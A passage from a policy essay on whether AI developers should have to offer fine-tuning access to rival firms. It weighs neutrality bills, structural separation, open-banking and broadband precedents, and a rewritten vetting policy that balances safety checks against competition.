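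The bill wouldn't require a developer to start offering fine-tuning. A developer that refuses everyone, as the leading ones appear to do with their newest models, treats all its customers the same.

A start-up could still argue that the developer favours its own coding agent. The report says neutrality should cover the developer's "own uses", but the bill refers only to *customers* that the developer owns or operates, and an in-house product team may not be a customer. A rule that clearly covered such teams could go too far, because developers constantly train new versions of their models and can't offer every experiment to the public. A narrower rule might apply only when a developer releases a product built on a specially tuned model, and require the developer to offer similar tuning to competing products.

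The bill could also backfire by making it legally riskier to offer fine-tuning to some customers than to none. A developer unsure whether its vetting would survive a complaint might close the service. The rejected start-up would still have no access, and the banks and hospitals that had passed the checks would lose theirs.

### Separation, equal access and open models

Narechania and Sitaraman would prefer to stop companies from running certain businesses together. Their model is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which generally barred railways from carrying goods they had a stake in, so they had no reason to favour their own shipments. Such a rule is easy to enforce because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business.

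Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separation mainly for cloud companies. If Congress applied it to models and the products built on them, OpenAI would have to give up Codex and Anthropic would have to give up Claude Code. Neither company would then have its own coding tool to protect, but users could lose the benefits of developing a model and a tool together. A separated developer could still favour some customers over others, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal-access rules.

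They consider equal access alone a second-best solution, because regulators have to investigate individual decisions and customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. But they would extend equal access to foundation models so that app developers could "tweak" them. This comes closer to a right to customize than anything in the neutrality bill, though they don't specify whether this access includes fine-tuning or how a developer could refuse a dangerous customer.

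*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies access to models as one of four chokepoints in the AI industry. Corrigan warns that a developer might cut off a rival app or force its maker to share data. He recommends public funding for open models and for smaller models that need less computing power, rules that let people move their data between services, and limits on self-preferencing by app stores and similar platforms. The report does not propose a duty to supply models.

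For a start-up that can't get approval to fine-tune a closed model, a good open model is probably the most useful option, since no competitor can deny the start-up access. The safety drawback is that nobody can vet the people who download it.

### What a developer could do without a new law

Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that companies will restrain themselves without pressure from policymakers. But a developer that expects to defend its vetting in court has some reason to make it fair, since fair procedures help show that a safety concern is genuine.

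| Safeguard | How it stops vetting from excluding rivals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria tied to risk | Makes unexplained refusals and unwritten conditions harder | Attackers learn what to fake |
| Vetting team separate from product teams | Keeps product managers from blocking competitors or reading their plans | More staff, and less contact with engineers who know the model |
| Limits on using customers' data | Makes it harder to copy customers' products | Compliance is hard to check |
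| Supervised training for small firms | Avoids approval costs that only large firms can afford | Monitoring costs, and less freedom for the start-up |
| The same rules for the developer's own products | Stops those products from skipping checks | Slower releases |

One rule could be to publish the criteria for access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiered criteria. Anyone could use deliberately limited models, even anonymously. More capable models would require registration and proof of identity, and only vetted organizations could use models at or near the frontier. The paper warns against using concerns about frontier systems to justify restricting access to systems that pose little risk.

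The scale concerns access, but it would also suit fine-tuning. Each restriction should also have a review date, because vetting the firms that use a model does less good once open models are as capable.

Developers can also vary the checks by field. Anthropic has separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and *After the Award* (2026) includes the latter in its survey of programs that give academics access to AI. A translation company shouldn't have to pass a check designed for people working with biological viruses. The developer would still need to test whether tuning had accidentally damaged the safeguards in the company's model.

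A developer could have a separate team vet fine-tuning applications and tell product managers nothing about them. Developers also have to protect secrets when they let outside evaluators examine their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points to methods from other industries, such as dividing duties among staff and appointing a liaison, but warns that wider access can strain a company's staff. The vetting and product teams would still answer to the same chief executive, who may want a rival refused, so an outside reviewer for appeals would offer better protection.

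A developer's safety staff may need to look at customers' training examples to check whether someone is teaching a model to write malware, but the developer can promise that only they will look, and only for that purpose. A record of who opened the files would help if a customer later suspected copying. Putting the promise in the contract gives the customer grounds to sue if the developer breaks it.

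In the earlier example, approval cost $200,000 a year, but fine-tuning was worth only $40,000 to the smaller company. The developer could offer start-ups supervised training, a cheaper route that replaces the audit with closer monitoring and limits on use. If this costs $25,000 a year per customer, the start-up could pay all of it and still gain $15,000. If it costs $60,000, someone else has to contribute at least $20,000. The limits on use would become a problem as the start-up grew, but by then it might be able to afford the full audit.

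Developers could be required to vet their own products under the same rules they apply to other firms. A developer is unlikely to tolerate a two-month queue for long if its own coding agent has to wait in it. Equal rules do less to discourage expensive requirements, since a $200,000 audit is trivial to a company with billions in revenue.

### Evidence from banking and broadband

Britain has tried compulsory access in banking. The CMA ordered nine large banks and building societies to let other companies read customers' account data or make payments from their accounts, if the customers consent. The system, called open banking, began in January 2018 under a 2017 order, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026).

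People adopted open banking slowly at first. In March 2021, 1 in 17 consumers and businesses used it, and by March 2025, 1 in 5 did, according to the *Open Banking Impact Report* from Open Banking Limited, the company that oversees the system. The company's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026) counted 36 million payments in January 2026 and more than 17.5 million user connections, though someone who uses two brands can count as two connections.

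Compulsory access brought many more users but no increase in the number of companies offering these services. Open Banking Limited (2025) reported that 33 companies had left the market since 2022 and 23 had joined, leaving 145. These figures can't show how much of this change would have happened without the order.

The most useful lesson for fine-tuning is that a regulator can do the vetting instead of the incumbents. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, decides which companies are safe enough to connect to banks. A bank can refuse an authorised company only for documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to the regulator. This separates safety from competition much more thoroughly than a vetting team inside the bank could. No regulator does the same for fine-tuning customers, and creating one would take time and expertise.

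Broadband is a closer parallel to customization. British regulators made BT, the former telephone monopoly, open its local lines to competitors, who could install their own equipment and upgrade the service instead of just reselling BT's. In *Unbundling the incumbent*, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) found that these competitors increased broadband take-up in the UK only in the early years, but continued to improve quality after the market matured. Competition from cable networks, which had no duty to share their lines, increased both take-up and quality.

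If AI follows the same pattern as telephone access, a right to fine-tune would mainly lead to better specialist products, and competition from independently developed models would help at least as much. But telephone lines stayed in use for decades, which gave regulators time to settle the terms of access, while a frontier model can be out of date before a regulator finishes its first consultation.

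### Objections to compulsory access

A neutrality rule partly addresses the Supreme Court's worry in *Trinko* about judges setting prices, because judges would only have to compare what two customers pay.

The comparison fails when one of the customers is the developer itself. In the earlier example, a rival that paid $12 per user for the model lost $2 by matching the developer's $15 price. If the developer "charges" its own tool the same $12, the tool also loses $2 on paper, but the company still makes $10 if the model costs nothing to supply. A regulator would need something like the EU's margin-squeeze test to catch this, and that test involves the kind of calculation the Court wanted to avoid.

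Another objection is that forced sharing discourages investment. Barnett makes a related argument against early restrictions on AI partnerships and investments, which he thinks would leave start-ups short of money and computing power. By his count, 13 large technology firms invested in 648 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025. The neutrality bill wouldn't ban such investments, but it would make some less attractive by forbidding special treatment for the companies that receive them. It would probably do less to discourage spending on models, because developers could still set their own prices. A price cap would pose a greater risk to that spending.

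AT&T's 1956 antitrust settlement offers some support for requiring companies to share technology. AT&T agreed to license more than 7,800 patents for free, and Corrigan cites research that found a 15% increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. But AT&T had already made those inventions, so the result doesn't show how a permanent duty to share would affect future research. The settlement also barred AT&T from other industries, so it had no products to protect there, while an AI developer with its own coding agent would have more reason to resist sharing.

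Compulsory access could also force a developer to serve a customer it considers dangerous. If the developer needed a regulator's permission to cut off a customer, that permission might come after an attack. The developer should be able to suspend a customer immediately, provided it explains why within a few days and an outside reviewer can reverse the decision. A wrongly suspended start-up would then lose days of service, whereas Windsurf lost its direct access for weeks.

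The reviewer shouldn't simply defer to the developer. A developer would get much of the blame if a customer it approved carried out an attack, but it would suffer little of the harm from wrongly rejecting a start-up. It therefore has a reason to refuse too many applicants even if it doesn't care about competition. The reviewer could give the developer the benefit of the doubt when a model is new and very capable, and expect stronger evidence as the model ages.

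### Rewriting a vetting policy

Here is an invented policy, with the parts that favour incumbents in bold:

> Fine-tuning of our newest model is available to **companies with at least $10 million in annual revenue**. Applicants must provide **an independent security audit from the past year**, **a full description of their planned product** and **a promise that it will not compete with ours**. We test every **customer's** tuned model for dangerous abilities before it goes live. **We consider applications as capacity allows and may refuse any of them without giving a reason.**

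| Clause | How it favours incumbents | What it may do for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue | Excludes start-ups even if their security is excellent | Large firms may be easier to identify and hold responsible |
| Compulsory audit | Costs a small firm about as much as a large one | Shows that thieves can't easily get in |
| Product description | Shows the developer its rivals' plans | May reveal a dangerous use |
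| Promise not to compete | Excludes rivals directly | Nothing |
| Tests for customers only | Exempts the developer's own products | Nothing |
| No deadline or reasons | Hides bias and allows endless delay | Makes the checks harder to evade |

The developer could keep the useful part of each clause and drop the rest:

> Fine-tuning of our newest model is available to any business whose identity and owners we can verify. Applicants must either provide an independent security audit from the past year or train and run their model in our supervised environment, where we require physical security keys, limit use and monitor every request. They must tell us whether the model will work on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but need not describe their product. A safety team independent of our product teams reviews applications in the order they arrive, decides within 15 working days and tells rejected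 applicants what to fix. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but an outside reviewer can see them on appeal. We test every tuned model, including those in our own products, for dangerous abilities before it goes live. We may suspend a model immediately if we see signs of danger, and will explain why within three working days.

Even if the new policy is just as strict with each customer, it may increase the total risk because it admits more customers. Suppose the old policy admitted 100 customers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a serious incident. That averages one incident every ten years. With 500 such customers, it would be one every two years. To keep the total risk the same, the developer would have to cut the risk per customer to 0.02%.

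Closer supervision of small firms might limit the safety risk of letting them customize a model. If it didn't, the developer could cap the number of customers and keep admitting them in order of application, which would limit the risk without reserving places for large companies.
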